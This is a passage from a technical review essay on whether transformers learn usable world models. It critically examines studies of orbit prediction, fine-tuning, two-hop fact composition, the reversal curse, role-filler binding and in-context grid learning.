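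Models can group states this way and still represent them separately. In the random-walk taxi model, 91% of the intersection directions were closest to the average direction for their own set of legal moves, yet Beckmann and colleagues could identify nearly every intersection individually. They suggest that the grouping helps, because a model that confuses two intersections with the same legal moves will still make a legal move.

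Random labels may also be an unfair test for Othello. A model that represented the board square by square would tend to predict the same label for two boards that differ by one disc, because their representations would be similar. This would lower its score for distinguishing states even though its representation was correct.

Pretrained models do better than untrained ones on more natural tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the models to answer three questions about the board, such as whether black or white has more discs. The pretrained transformer answered that question correctly 96% of the time, and the untrained one 75%. The pretrained model beat the untrained one in every design and on all three questions, so pretraining had clearly given the models something they could use for new tasks.

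Vafa and colleagues write that models with better probe scores transfer better to these questions. They report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy and a ratio that combines the two scores, but leave out the signs. Recalculating the correlations from their published figures for all ten models gives almost exactly the same sizes, but all three are negative, meaning that models with better probe scores did worse. An untrained recurrent network with an extreme score strongly influences this result, so it is not a sound basis for concluding that a good probe score is harmful. But the figures don't support the claim that models with better scores transfer better, and the Othello scores are weak evidence about whether a model's board representation is available for other tasks.

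### Planets and nonsensical forces

In the best-known part of the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues simulated planetary orbits in ten million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the positions of the planets and suns, about 20 billion tokens in all. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an *R²* above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. A baseline that assumes each planet stays where it is also works fairly well one step ahead, but 100 steps ahead the model's squared error was roughly a thousandth of the baseline's.

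In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine everything that happens next, so they make up the state. In this experiment, the labels were simple linear functions of the state instead of random. The fine-tuned models often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

They also tested whether the model could learn to predict force, which Newton's law gives as

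$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. They fine-tuned the model on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five random samples of predictions gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)), which does not involve distance at all. When they gave a simple predictor the true state, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

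Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which probably reads too much into the formulas. All five samples came from the same kind of simulated system and the same fine-tuned model, which computes a single function. Symbolic regression tends to give unstable results when no short formula fits, so it is safer to conclude that the model's predictions followed no simple law.

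A small experiment in their appendix used actual language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt contained 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and the outcomes for ten of them. The models had to predict the other outcomes without being told that they were forces. The masses in one system are constant, so each outcome equals a constant *k* divided by *r²*, where *r* is the planet's distance from the sun. A single example is therefore enough to find *k*. In the prompt they print, multiplying each of the first two outcomes by *r²* gives about 0.0212.

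Most of the models' predictions were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training data, so most likely they either did not recognise that it applied or could not carry out hundreds of calculations accurately. The experiment tested models from 2025 on only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence about current models.

### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit model's failure partly to its 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with a random vector, so the model has to learn from data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. The best linear fit between the trained model's bin vectors and the true coordinates had an *R²* of only about 0.86. A circular orbit plotted from these vectors appeared as four blurred clusters. They argue that a model without an accurate map of space can't work out distances, and so can't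 work out forces.

This is plausible but incomplete. The model predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers may contain a better map than its bin vectors do. Separate tokens also don't always prevent a model from learning a smooth scale. For example, GPT-J uses a helix to represent the numbers from 0 to 99.

The number of bins does seem to matter. In experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the map roughly followed

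$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of training tokens. By this formula, a model with ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

They then gave a transformer plain coordinates instead of bins. Small errors built up as the model continued an orbit from its own predictions, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. To prevent this, they added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the model learned to handle imperfect ones. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the models with bins at every amount of data they tried.

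The improved model was still closer to Kepler than to Newton. When it could use 100 previous positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an *R²* of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When the researchers let it use only the last two positions, the pattern reversed, with about 0.999 for force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough because, over a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give

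$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\lVert \vec r_t\rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. The last term is the sun's pull, which is the only difficult part of the calculation.

These results refute the claim that transformers cannot learn Newtonian forces from orbits, but they support the weaker claim that training does not guarantee good representations. Liu and colleagues already knew which law they were looking for, and they obtained the Newtonian model by deliberately limiting its context. This limit also made its predictions less accurate than those of models with longer contexts. Developers who select models only for accurate prediction will therefore tend to get models that fit ellipses instead of computing forces.

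Liu and colleagues' task was also easier than the original because the sun had the same mass in every orbit, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied it. Two positions are enough to calculate how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly the sun is pulling it, so a model with such a short context could not have worked out the force if the mass had varied. Liu and colleagues also measured success with linear probes rather than the inductive bias probe, so it is not known whether their Newtonian model would learn new physics tasks more easily.

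A less drastic change can also help. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and the task of predicting the next token, but also trained the model to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The model's forecasts improved, although it did not use this extra output to make them. Researchers again had to use their knowledge of physics to decide what the model should attend to.

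### What fine-tuning can erase

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit model and used its subsequent behavior to infer what it had learned. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may destroy the representation researchers are looking for.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment to check this. They first left the pretrained model unchanged and trained a linear probe on its activity. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw coordinates. When they then fine-tuned the whole model to predict force, the correlation dropped to 0.05. The fine-tuned model encoded speed and distance from the sun less clearly than before, though it still encoded mass.

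Internò and colleagues blame narrow fine-tuning data. All the examples came from systems whose sun had the same mass, so the model could fit them with shortcuts and lose information it would need elsewhere. This could explain the poor force predictions for our own solar system, but it can't fully explain the nonsensical formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with suns of different masses.

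The linear probe's success is also less impressive than it sounds. Its average error was about 25%, so it did not recover Newton's law exactly. A planet's acceleration is roughly the difference between its last two displacements, so a model that represents where the planet has been and where it will go next already contains much of the information about force, whether or not it calculates a force. Researchers could help settle whether it does by editing the activity that the probe reads and checking whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly.

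A model's performance after fine-tuning therefore does not show whether it had the representation beforehand. Internò and colleagues also studied models that had been trained to predict a star's explosion but did so poorly. A linear probe on one of these models predicted the star's energy with an error of about 140%. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18% because it taught the model to predict the energy.

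Fine-tuning is a better test of whether a representation is available for a new task, as the first premise requires. If ordinary fine-tuning erases what a model has learned about speed and distance, that knowledge is not available through ordinary fine-tuning, even if the model had it beforehand. A method that changes less of the model may still make the knowledge available. When Internò and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer, the correlation with the true force was 0.65. Availability therefore depends on both what the model already represents and how it learns the new task. Language models usually receive new tasks in a prompt, which leaves their weights unchanged, so this kind of erasure cannot explain their failures on those tasks.

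## Combining facts that were learned separately

A model can learn two facts and still be unable to combine them. Suppose it learns from one document that Mara Lund is married to Tomas Reed, and from another that Tomas Reed was born in Leeds. To answer "Where was Mara Lund's spouse born?", the model must combine both facts, which researchers call two-hop inference. Reed is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts but does not appear in the question.

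A person who knew both facts could recall one and then the other. A transformer that has to answer immediately runs through its layers only once, so it must identify Reed early enough for the remaining layers to retrieve his birthplace, and those layers must be able to retrieve it. A model that correctly completes "Tomas Reed was born in" may retrieve the birthplace in its early layers, which have already run by the time it identifies Reed as an intermediate result.

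In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on invented facts. They found that models can learn two-hop inference through grokking, long after fitting their training data, but that this inference fails for facts that never appeared in a combination during training.

### Facts that a model has only met alone

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used a similar design to find out why. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and gave each entity 20 random facts of the form "entity, relation, entity". Their eight-layer transformer learned all 40,000 facts individually. It also learned 273,600 two-hop examples, each of which gave a starting entity, two relations and the final answer, but not the bridge. These examples used only 38,000 of the facts, so the other 2,000 appeared in training only as single facts.

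The facts were arbitrary symbols, but Lund's marriage and Reed's birthplace can stand in for them. If both facts had appeared in other combined questions during training, the model eventually answered every new question that joined them correctly. If only the birthplace had appeared in such questions, the model was right over 80% of the time. If the birthplace had not, accuracy stayed near zero, whether or not the marriage had. The model therefore needed training on combined questions that used Reed's birthplace, but mostly didn't need it for Lund's marriage.

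The researchers used the logit lens to locate the bridge entity. This method applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which tokens that layer favours. By layer 5, the model strongly favoured the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. In later layers, the final answer became more likely at the position of the second relation. Early in training, the answer became likely without any clear sign of the bridge entity, so the model had probably memorised whole combinations at that stage.

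They then tested whether the model represents a bridge entity in the same way in different contexts. In the example, they would take the question about Lund's spouse and replace the layer-5 activity for Reed with activity from an unrelated fact that also leads to Reed, such as who played drums on a certain album. If the model still answers Leeds, its later layers can use either version. Early in training, these replacements usually failed. Replacements from facts that had appeared in combinations began to work at about the time the model began to generalise. Replacements from the other facts began to work later, as the model learned to answer questions like the one in which only the birthplace had appeared in combinations.

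By the end of training, then, the model represented the bridge entity in a form that was stable across contexts and used in the computation. The first premise requires both properties, but the model still could not answer many of the questions.

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to a division of labour between the layers, which works like an enquiry office where each question goes first to Alice and then to Bob. Alice has a card for every fact. When someone asks where Reed was born, she finds the answer and Bob reads it out. When someone asks where Lund's spouse was born, Alice finds that the spouse is Reed, and Bob has to look up Reed's birthplace. Bob only has cards for facts he has needed before, so if he has never needed Reed's birthplace, he can't answer, even though Alice has the card.

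Several experiments support this account. When the researchers stopped layers 6 to 8 from attending to the position that held the bridge, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Stopping the same layers from attending to the entity in a single-fact question made little difference, because earlier layers had already found the answer. The strongest evidence came from giving layers 6 to 8 extra training on the neglected facts, presented as internal activity instead of words. Accuracy then rose substantially on the questions that the model had been failing. The extra training included only single facts, so the model could not have memorised the combinations.

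A failure at two-hop inference is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a representation of the bridge entity, and better evidence that a stored fact may be available to only some layers. This still supports the second premise, though for a narrower reason than sceptics usually give.

### Using the same layers twice

If the problem is that later layers lack the facts stored in earlier ones, one solution is to use the same layers for both steps. Zhang and colleagues did this with a looped architecture, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. The activity passes through the same four layers twice, so they can in principle retrieve the same facts on the second pass as on the first.

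| Marriage had appeared in combinations | Birthplace had appeared in combinations | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | over 80% | 97% |
| Yes | No | near 0% | 97% |
| No | No | near 0% | 84% |

For this to work, an intermediate result has to resemble an ordinary input, because the shared layers process both. The researchers compared the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 with its vector at layer 1 when it was part of the input. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one.

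The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears from the table. In an appendix, the looped model scores only about 60% when neither fact had appeared in a combination. A Llama-style model scored 54% on the same test, and models trained on sentences from a real knowledge base scored 62–66%. A looped model with four layers scored only about 10%. But even the lower scores for the larger models are far above zero, so transformers are not inherently unable to combine facts they have only seen separately.

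Writing out the intermediate step should help for much the same reason. Once a model has written "Reed", the name enters the first layer as an ordinary token, and the layers that can retrieve his birthplace run again with the name available. The failures described here occur when a model has to answer in a single pass.

### The same failure in ordinary sentences

Arbitrary symbols might make the task unusually hard, so *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) used short biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had attributes such as a birthday and a university, as well as a friend and an enemy. Some people also appeared in statements that combined facts, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. The others appeared only in single facts, and so did all their friends and enemies.

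A small GPT-2 model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about the second group but only about 1% of two-hop questions. The researchers tried nine ways of adding to the training data, and none raised two-hop accuracy above 2%. For people in the first group, accuracy on two-hop questions left out of the final round of training reached 76%. Even for this group, accuracy on three-hop questions never exceeded 2%, so the model had not learned a general procedure for chaining facts.

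Added statements that left out the bridge, as the test questions do, raised accuracy for the first group to 54%, while added statements that named the bridge left it at 2%. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' account, because a model given the friend's name in the text can retrieve the friend's birthday in the usual way, so it is not trained to retrieve the birthday from an intermediate result.

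Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about people only if its training data includes those people in statements that combine facts. Their results support this for ordinary transformers with up to 774 million parameters, trained in the ordinary way. But the looped models combined some facts without such statements, and a small change to the training data can have a similar effect.

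### Identity bridges

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) adds trivial facts to the training data that map each bridge entity to itself, such as "Reed is Reed". The paper points out that standard training on single facts never requires a model to treat Reed as an answer and Reed as a subject as the same thing. Models trained on single facts and identity facts, but no combinations, answered nearly every two-hop question correctly in the simplest version of the task.

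To explain this, the researchers analysed a one-layer model that gives equal attention to every token. Each token adds a fixed score to every possible answer *y*, so the total for the question about Lund is

$$\text{score}(y) = W_{\text{Lund},\,y} + W_{\text{spouse},\,y} + W_{\text{birthplace},\,y}$$

The last two terms are the same whoever the question is about. The model can therefore be more likely to answer Leeds for Lund in particular only if it has a direct link from Lund to Leeds, and its training data never states that link.

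A small example shows where the link could come from. Training on "Lund's spouse is Reed", "Reed was born in Leeds" and "Reed is Reed" sets three of the four scores below:

| | Reed | Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Reed** | 1 | 1 |
| **Lund** | 1 | ? |

Gradient descent on this model favours tables with a small nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be lower when the rows follow the same pattern. Filling the blank with 1 gives a norm of 2, and filling it with 0 gives about 2.24, so training favours the link from Lund to Leeds. Without "Reed is Reed", the top-left score is also blank. The norm is then 2 whether both blanks are filled with 0 or both with 1, so training no longer favours the link.

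Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming a large number of entities and only one relation of each kind, so that everyone has a spouse, say, but no boss or teacher. The fully trained model gets every two-hop question right with identity facts and every one wrong without them. The restriction to one relation matters because if Lund also has a boss and a teacher, the model must link her directly to their birthplaces too, and those links don't indicate which birthplace belongs to which person. Accuracy fell in the one-layer model, in GPT-2 and in three more modern designs as the researchers increased the number of relations from one to nine.

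Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, prove two similar results for a model that learns where to attend. They show that training succeeds within a limited number of steps, whereas Lin and colleagues' proof concerns the limit of training. To prove this, they assume very large vectors, small initial weights and a low learning rate. They also train the attention part before the rest, start every token with a vector at right angles to all the others, and repeat the marriages and identity facts more often than the birthplaces. In their account, identity facts give Lund and Reed nearly the same internal vector, so what the model learns about Reed transfers to Lund. When they trained GPT-2 in the usual way, it scored 99.7% with identity facts and 0% without them.

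However, their test questions leave out the first relation. In the example, the prompt would be just "Lund, birthplace", and the correct answer would be Leeds. A model that treated Lund as if she were Reed would pass this test, but it would presumably also give Reed's birthplace when asked for Lund's own. Xu and colleagues describe the process as analogy and acknowledge that analogies can lead to false conclusions. Their theorem explains well how a property can spread between associated entities, but it does not show that a model can follow two relations in order.

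Lin and colleagues found signs of the same shortcut in pretrained language models that they fine-tuned on single facts. Models that learned to answer a two-hop question about the birthplace of a novel's author also became more likely to complete "the novel was born in the city of" with that city. They may have linked the novel directly to the city. But the prompt makes little sense unless it refers to the author, so a model that inferred the author first would give the same answer.

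Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights restored much of the lost accuracy when there were many relations. In those models, the internal state for "Lund, spouse" moved towards the state for "Reed" during training. This shift looks more like real two-step inference and resembles the alignment that Zhang and colleagues found in looped models.

### Larger models

Karmim and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models with up to 175 billion parameters answer two-hop questions much less reliably than the single questions that make them up, and that commercial models from 2024 and 2025 have the same weakness. The cause is hard to establish in such models because outsiders can't check which facts appeared together in the training data. A correct answer may also come from memory rather than from combining the facts, although in at least one case, replacing an intermediate concept inside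 Claude changed its answer to match the new concept.

Researchers also disagree about what happens inside these models. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, a 2024 study suggested that the bridge entity often emerges too late for the remaining layers to use it. In response, a 2026 study reported that the final answer can sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the bridge, which suggests that the model does not always find the bridge first.

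The newest large experiment tests models only on facts given in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of text. The test prompts gave three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the models had to give Bob's birth year immediately. No model reliably did better than guessing among the three years, which would be right a third of the time. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

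This result is surprising because the prompt contained everything the models needed. It suggests that where a fact is stored is only part of the difficulty. But the models had only been trained to predict text, and they were small by current standards. Allen-Zhu thinks that larger models may well learn the skill, and recommends adding examples of such reasoning early in training. The experiment is evidence that training on a trillion tokens of ordinary text does not guarantee even simple two-hop inference, but we can conclude little from it about the strongest current models.

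### The reversal curse

A model can also fail to use a single fact in the opposite direction, which is called the reversal curse. After learning that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone, it may be unable to identify Mary Stone's husband. This failure is easy to miss with famous people because facts about them usually appear in the training data in both directions.

Wang and Sun (2025) argue in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that the model fails to bind two roles of the same concept. Mary Stone is the answer in one question and the subject in the other. If the model represents her differently in each role, it can't use what it learned about her as the answer when she is the subject. An identity bridge would connect the two representations.

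They first represented each person with a single learned vector instead of a name. They trained models on facts about one group of people in both directions and facts about another group in only one direction, then tested the missing direction. They scored the models by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, so ordinary transformers can learn the general rule that if a woman is a man's wife, he is her husband.

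When the researchers replaced the single vectors with two-token names, accuracy fell to 0.0% in every standard model they tried. However, the single-vector version may have given the models much of the solution. It appears to have used the same vector for a person as subject and as answer, so the models did not need to learn that the two were the same.

Names cause a further problem. Inside the model, a feed-forward layer builds the vector for each person from a set of active units. Let *a* and *b* be the vectors for two people, and *α* and *β* the activity of the units that produce them. When the model learns from an example that involves both, a training step with learning rate *η* changes *a* by

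$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

where *L* is the error that training tries to reduce. The first term moves *a* in the intended direction, and the other is interference from *b*. If Mary Stone and Mary Smith each activate two units equally and have one in common, the interference is half as strong as the intended change, assuming that the two gradients are the same size.

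Wang and Sun proposed a remedy for each problem. To make representations consistent, they trained the model to predict the internal vector of the answer instead of its name. The model then learned reversals, but performance fell in deeper models and when more people shared each first name or surname. To reduce interference, they added a memory layer, which has very many units but activates only a few for each name. Using both methods together worked much better, but adding only a memory layer to a standard model did not help.

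These experiments are good evidence that consistent representations help with reversal. They are less direct evidence that inconsistency causes the reversal curse in large language models, because the researchers inferred the cause from the fact that the remedy worked. The researchers also had to know in advance where the model would represent each person, and relied on every name referring to exactly one person. They acknowledge that their memory layer would make learning harder if one person had several names.

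### Roles and fillers

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) found that many networks represent the structure that distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats" quite systematically. It describes a sentence as a set of fillers (the words) in roles (subject, verb and object). If transformers were generally bad at binding concepts to roles, they should struggle with this distinction too.

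Adding up the vectors for the words would lose the roles. If "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), the total is (4, 3) in either order. One solution, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987, is to multiply every number in a filler's vector by every number in its role's vector before adding. With (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object, and leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

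$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each word keeps the same vector in both roles, but the results differ. The general formula is

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where *fᵢ* and *rᵢ* are the vectors for a filler and its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result.

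McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks use something like this with a method called DISCOVER. They choose a set of roles and adjust the formula's vectors so that its output matches a network's activity as closely as possible. They then replace that activity with the formula's output and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer. The formula is restrictive enough that this test can fail. In a network that reversed lists of letters, the formula worked almost perfectly when the roles were based on each letter's position counted from both ends, but poorly when positions were counted only from the left.

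The researchers applied the method most thoroughly to GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The tasks covered arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. When the roles were designed for each task, replacing the model's representations of the input at every layer lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points.

The researchers also used the formula to make precise edits to the model's representations. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they could subtract "polite" as a description of the object and add it as a description of the subject. The model then usually responded as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 types of edit, it gave the intended answer 90% of the time on average. To move a word to a new role, the researchers had to edit the representations of other words too, so the model seems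 to spread information about structure across the sentence.

To test whether the model combines roles and fillers systematically, instead of storing each pair separately, they left some pairs out when fitting the formula. For example, they might fit it without any sentence whose subject was "scientist". The formula still predicted the model's activity for the omitted pairs well enough to beat a strong baseline in five of the six tasks, all except arithmetic. The same vector for "scientist" must therefore work fairly well in different roles. Wang and Sun found this kind of consistency missing, but the reversal curse affects facts stored in the model's weights, whereas here the model gets the words and their roles from the prompt.

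A good approximation doesn't show that the network uses the same roles as the formula. The researchers chose the roles, and a formula with more detailed roles than the network uses can still fit it perfectly. The fit also doesn't show how the network produces this structure, or that it carries out the multiplication in the formula. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) argues that the same hypothesis can explain why a range of other interpretability methods work, which makes the hypothesis more attractive but doesn't settle these questions.

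A network can have this structure and still fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out when they fitted the formula, but not out of the networks' training, so the networks may have already seen every pair. They point to earlier experiments in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. They suggest that training may organise only the combinations it includes. For example, a table of word vectors might satisfy "king − man + woman = queen" because training adjusted all four vectors, but if "queen" never appeared in the training data, its vector would be arbitrary and the equation would fail.

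## Using structure given only in the prompt

Outsiders can rarely check a model's training data, but they can invent an arbitrary structure and put it in the prompt. The model then has to learn the structure from the prompt, because it can't have learned it in training. Researchers call this in-context learning.

### Words on a hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk, moving one square up, down or sideways each time, and wrote down the words they passed, which gave a list beginning "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". Llama-3.1-8B received only this list and had to predict the next word. Any word next to the current one on the grid counted as correct. The 16 words can be arranged on the grid in about 21 trillion ways, so a random arrangement is almost certainly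 new to the model.

When the prompt contained enough of the walk, the model gave most of its probability to valid neighbours. Its internal activity also changed. The researchers averaged the activity for each word and plotted the averages using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The 16 words formed a recognisable grid along the first two directions.

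The model sometimes kept the structure it already knew alongside the new one. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the usual order stayed in the first two directions and the scrambled order appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to follow the scrambled order.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, measured how well a model's activity matches the grid with the distance correlation:

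$$D_C = \text{corr}\left(\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert_2,\; \lVert G_i - G_j \rVert_1\right)$$

Here *hᵢ* is the average activity for word *i*, and *Gᵢ* is its row and column. The first distance is the straight-line distance between two activity vectors, and the second is the number of steps between the words on the grid. If "apple" is in row 0, column 0 and "sand" is in row 1, column 2, they are three steps apart. A high correlation means that words farther apart on the grid tend to have more different activity. Even if the activity vectors formed a perfect four-by-four grid, the correlation would be only about 0.96, because the straight-line distance between words in different rows and columns is shorter than the number of steps.

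### Inert and deployable representations

Lepori and colleagues asked whether models can use such a map for anything else. They call a representation deployable in a context if it helps cause the model's response, and inert if it can be read out but doesn't affect the response. A representation is flexibly deployable if it is also deployable in contexts unlike the one that produced it. "Flexibly deployable" is close in meaning to "available for new tasks" in the first premise.

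The experiments used four open-weight models: Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo-2 with 13 billion. The models generally developed internal maps of grids and lines of 16 or 25 words, though some maps got worse again as the prompt grew longer.

The first experiment added only a short delay before the models had to use the map. When the walk began the models' own reply, they reliably continued it with a valid word. When the walk was in the user's message, a few formatting tokens came between it and the reply, and the models struggled. The maps were about equally good in both conditions, and longer walks did not help.

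In the second experiment, the prompt contained the walk and then examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two places below it. The models then had to apply the rule to another word. On the four-by-four grid, they got about 40% right on both this rule and one that moved only one place down.

These scores are even weaker than they look. Lepori and colleagues point out that, for the one-step rule, choosing a random neighbour would be right 33% of the time. They don't mention that the two-step rule has a similar shortcut. The six examples in the prompt use 12 of the 16 words, and the question uses a thirteenth. The answer must be one of the remaining three, so picking one of them at random would also be right a third of the time.

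The models could often work out the rule itself. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some scored over 75% on the same grid. Lepori and colleagues also found that the models' activity for a word reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than during the walk. Showing three complete rounds of the task first did not solve the problem.

"Inert" may not be quite the right description of this failure. If the map has faded by the time the model processes the examples, it is partly missing where the model needs it, rather than present but unused. Lepori and colleagues also inferred that the map was inert from the models' wrong answers, without editing the map to check whether anything depended on it. Either way, these models mostly could not use the grid for a new purpose.

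One likely cause, similar to the problem with two-hop inference, is that the map is clearest in late layers, which leaves few layers to use it. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making it available to earlier layers might help. Besides the map, the model needs to know which way is down. It has to work that out from the examples, because a rotated or mirrored grid would allow the same walks.

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Some of these models had partial success on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually but not always mentioned a grid of the right size. Their main difficulty was therefore probably reconstructing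 the grid and then using it. Developers have released stronger models since these four came out in 2025, so this is weak evidence about the best current models.

### A map or copied steps

A model can predict the next step of a walk without a map of the grid. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, points out that this copying is enough for the grid task. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the two must be neighbours, so "bird" is a valid prediction the next time "apple" appears.

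The copying circuit has two parts. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's activity. Induction heads then use this information to find the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word. Llama-3.1-8B normally gave about 90% of its probability to valid neighbours. When Arditi removed the 32 strongest induction heads, this fell to about 40%. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to about 30%, while removing 32 random heads left it at about 85%.

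Arditi argues that the map is a by-product of the previous-token heads. In a walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so each word's average activity becomes mixed with that of its neighbours. Arditi imitated this by giving each word a random vector *eᵢ* and adding the average vector of its neighbours, *N(i)*:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

After this single step, a plot of the vectors showed a clear grid. The reason is easiest to see on a large ring, where every word has two neighbours. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles, so their cosine similarity starts near 0. After mixing, it is about 0.67 for neighbours, about 0.17 for words two places apart and still near 0 for words further apart. Principal component analysis then produces a ring from these local similarities.

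If Arditi is right, we should expect models to struggle to use the map, as Lepori and colleagues found. But previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, while the grid appears only after many words. Arditi acknowledges that mixing alone doesn't explain this delay.

There is also some evidence that the map affects predictions. Park and colleagues shifted the current word's activity along the first three principal directions to match another word's position on the map. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that word 68% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift. Ransome (2026) deleted three directions that contained most of the map in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* The probability on valid neighbours fell from 89% to 70%, while deleting three random directions had no effect. Ransome concluded that the map is part of how the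 copying heads work.

Both results have another possible explanation. The directions that contain the map also help distinguish the 16 words, and copying requires the model to identify the current word. Deleting those directions could therefore damage copying directly, and shifting activity along them could make one word resemble another. Random directions are a weak control because three of them, in a model with 4,096 dimensions, normally contain almost no information about the words. A better control would delete directions that distinguish the words but don't reflect the grid.

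Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate the two explanations by mixing walks on a grid with walks on a ring. When both structures used the same 16 words in equal amounts, both layouts were visible in the model's activity, along different directions. They argue that copying would have produced a single blurred layout. But copying that adds neighbours from both structures to each word might also leave both layouts visible. Their numerical evidence is also weak. Their measure falls as neighbours' activity becomes more similar, but in the ring experiment it rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the walk got longer.

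They then took pairs of prompts that ended in the same word, one with a walk on the grid and one with a walk on the ring, and patched the model's activity at that word from one prompt into the other. In late layers, this transferred nearly all of the model's preference for one structure's neighbours. It also raised the scores of neighbours that had never appeared next to that word in the receiving prompt. But they may well have appeared next to it in the prompt that supplied the activity, so the patch could have transferred an answer that the model had already copied from that prompt.

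A general "grid minus ring" direction is less open to this objection, because the researchers computed it from many other prompts. Adding it to the model's activity moved the model's preference about 45% of the way from ring to grid, while control directions had almost no effect. The effect was much weaker for neighbours that the prompt had not shown. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both copies transitions and infers the overall structure. That may be right, but the evidence for copying is considerably stronger.

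### Rules that copying can't follow

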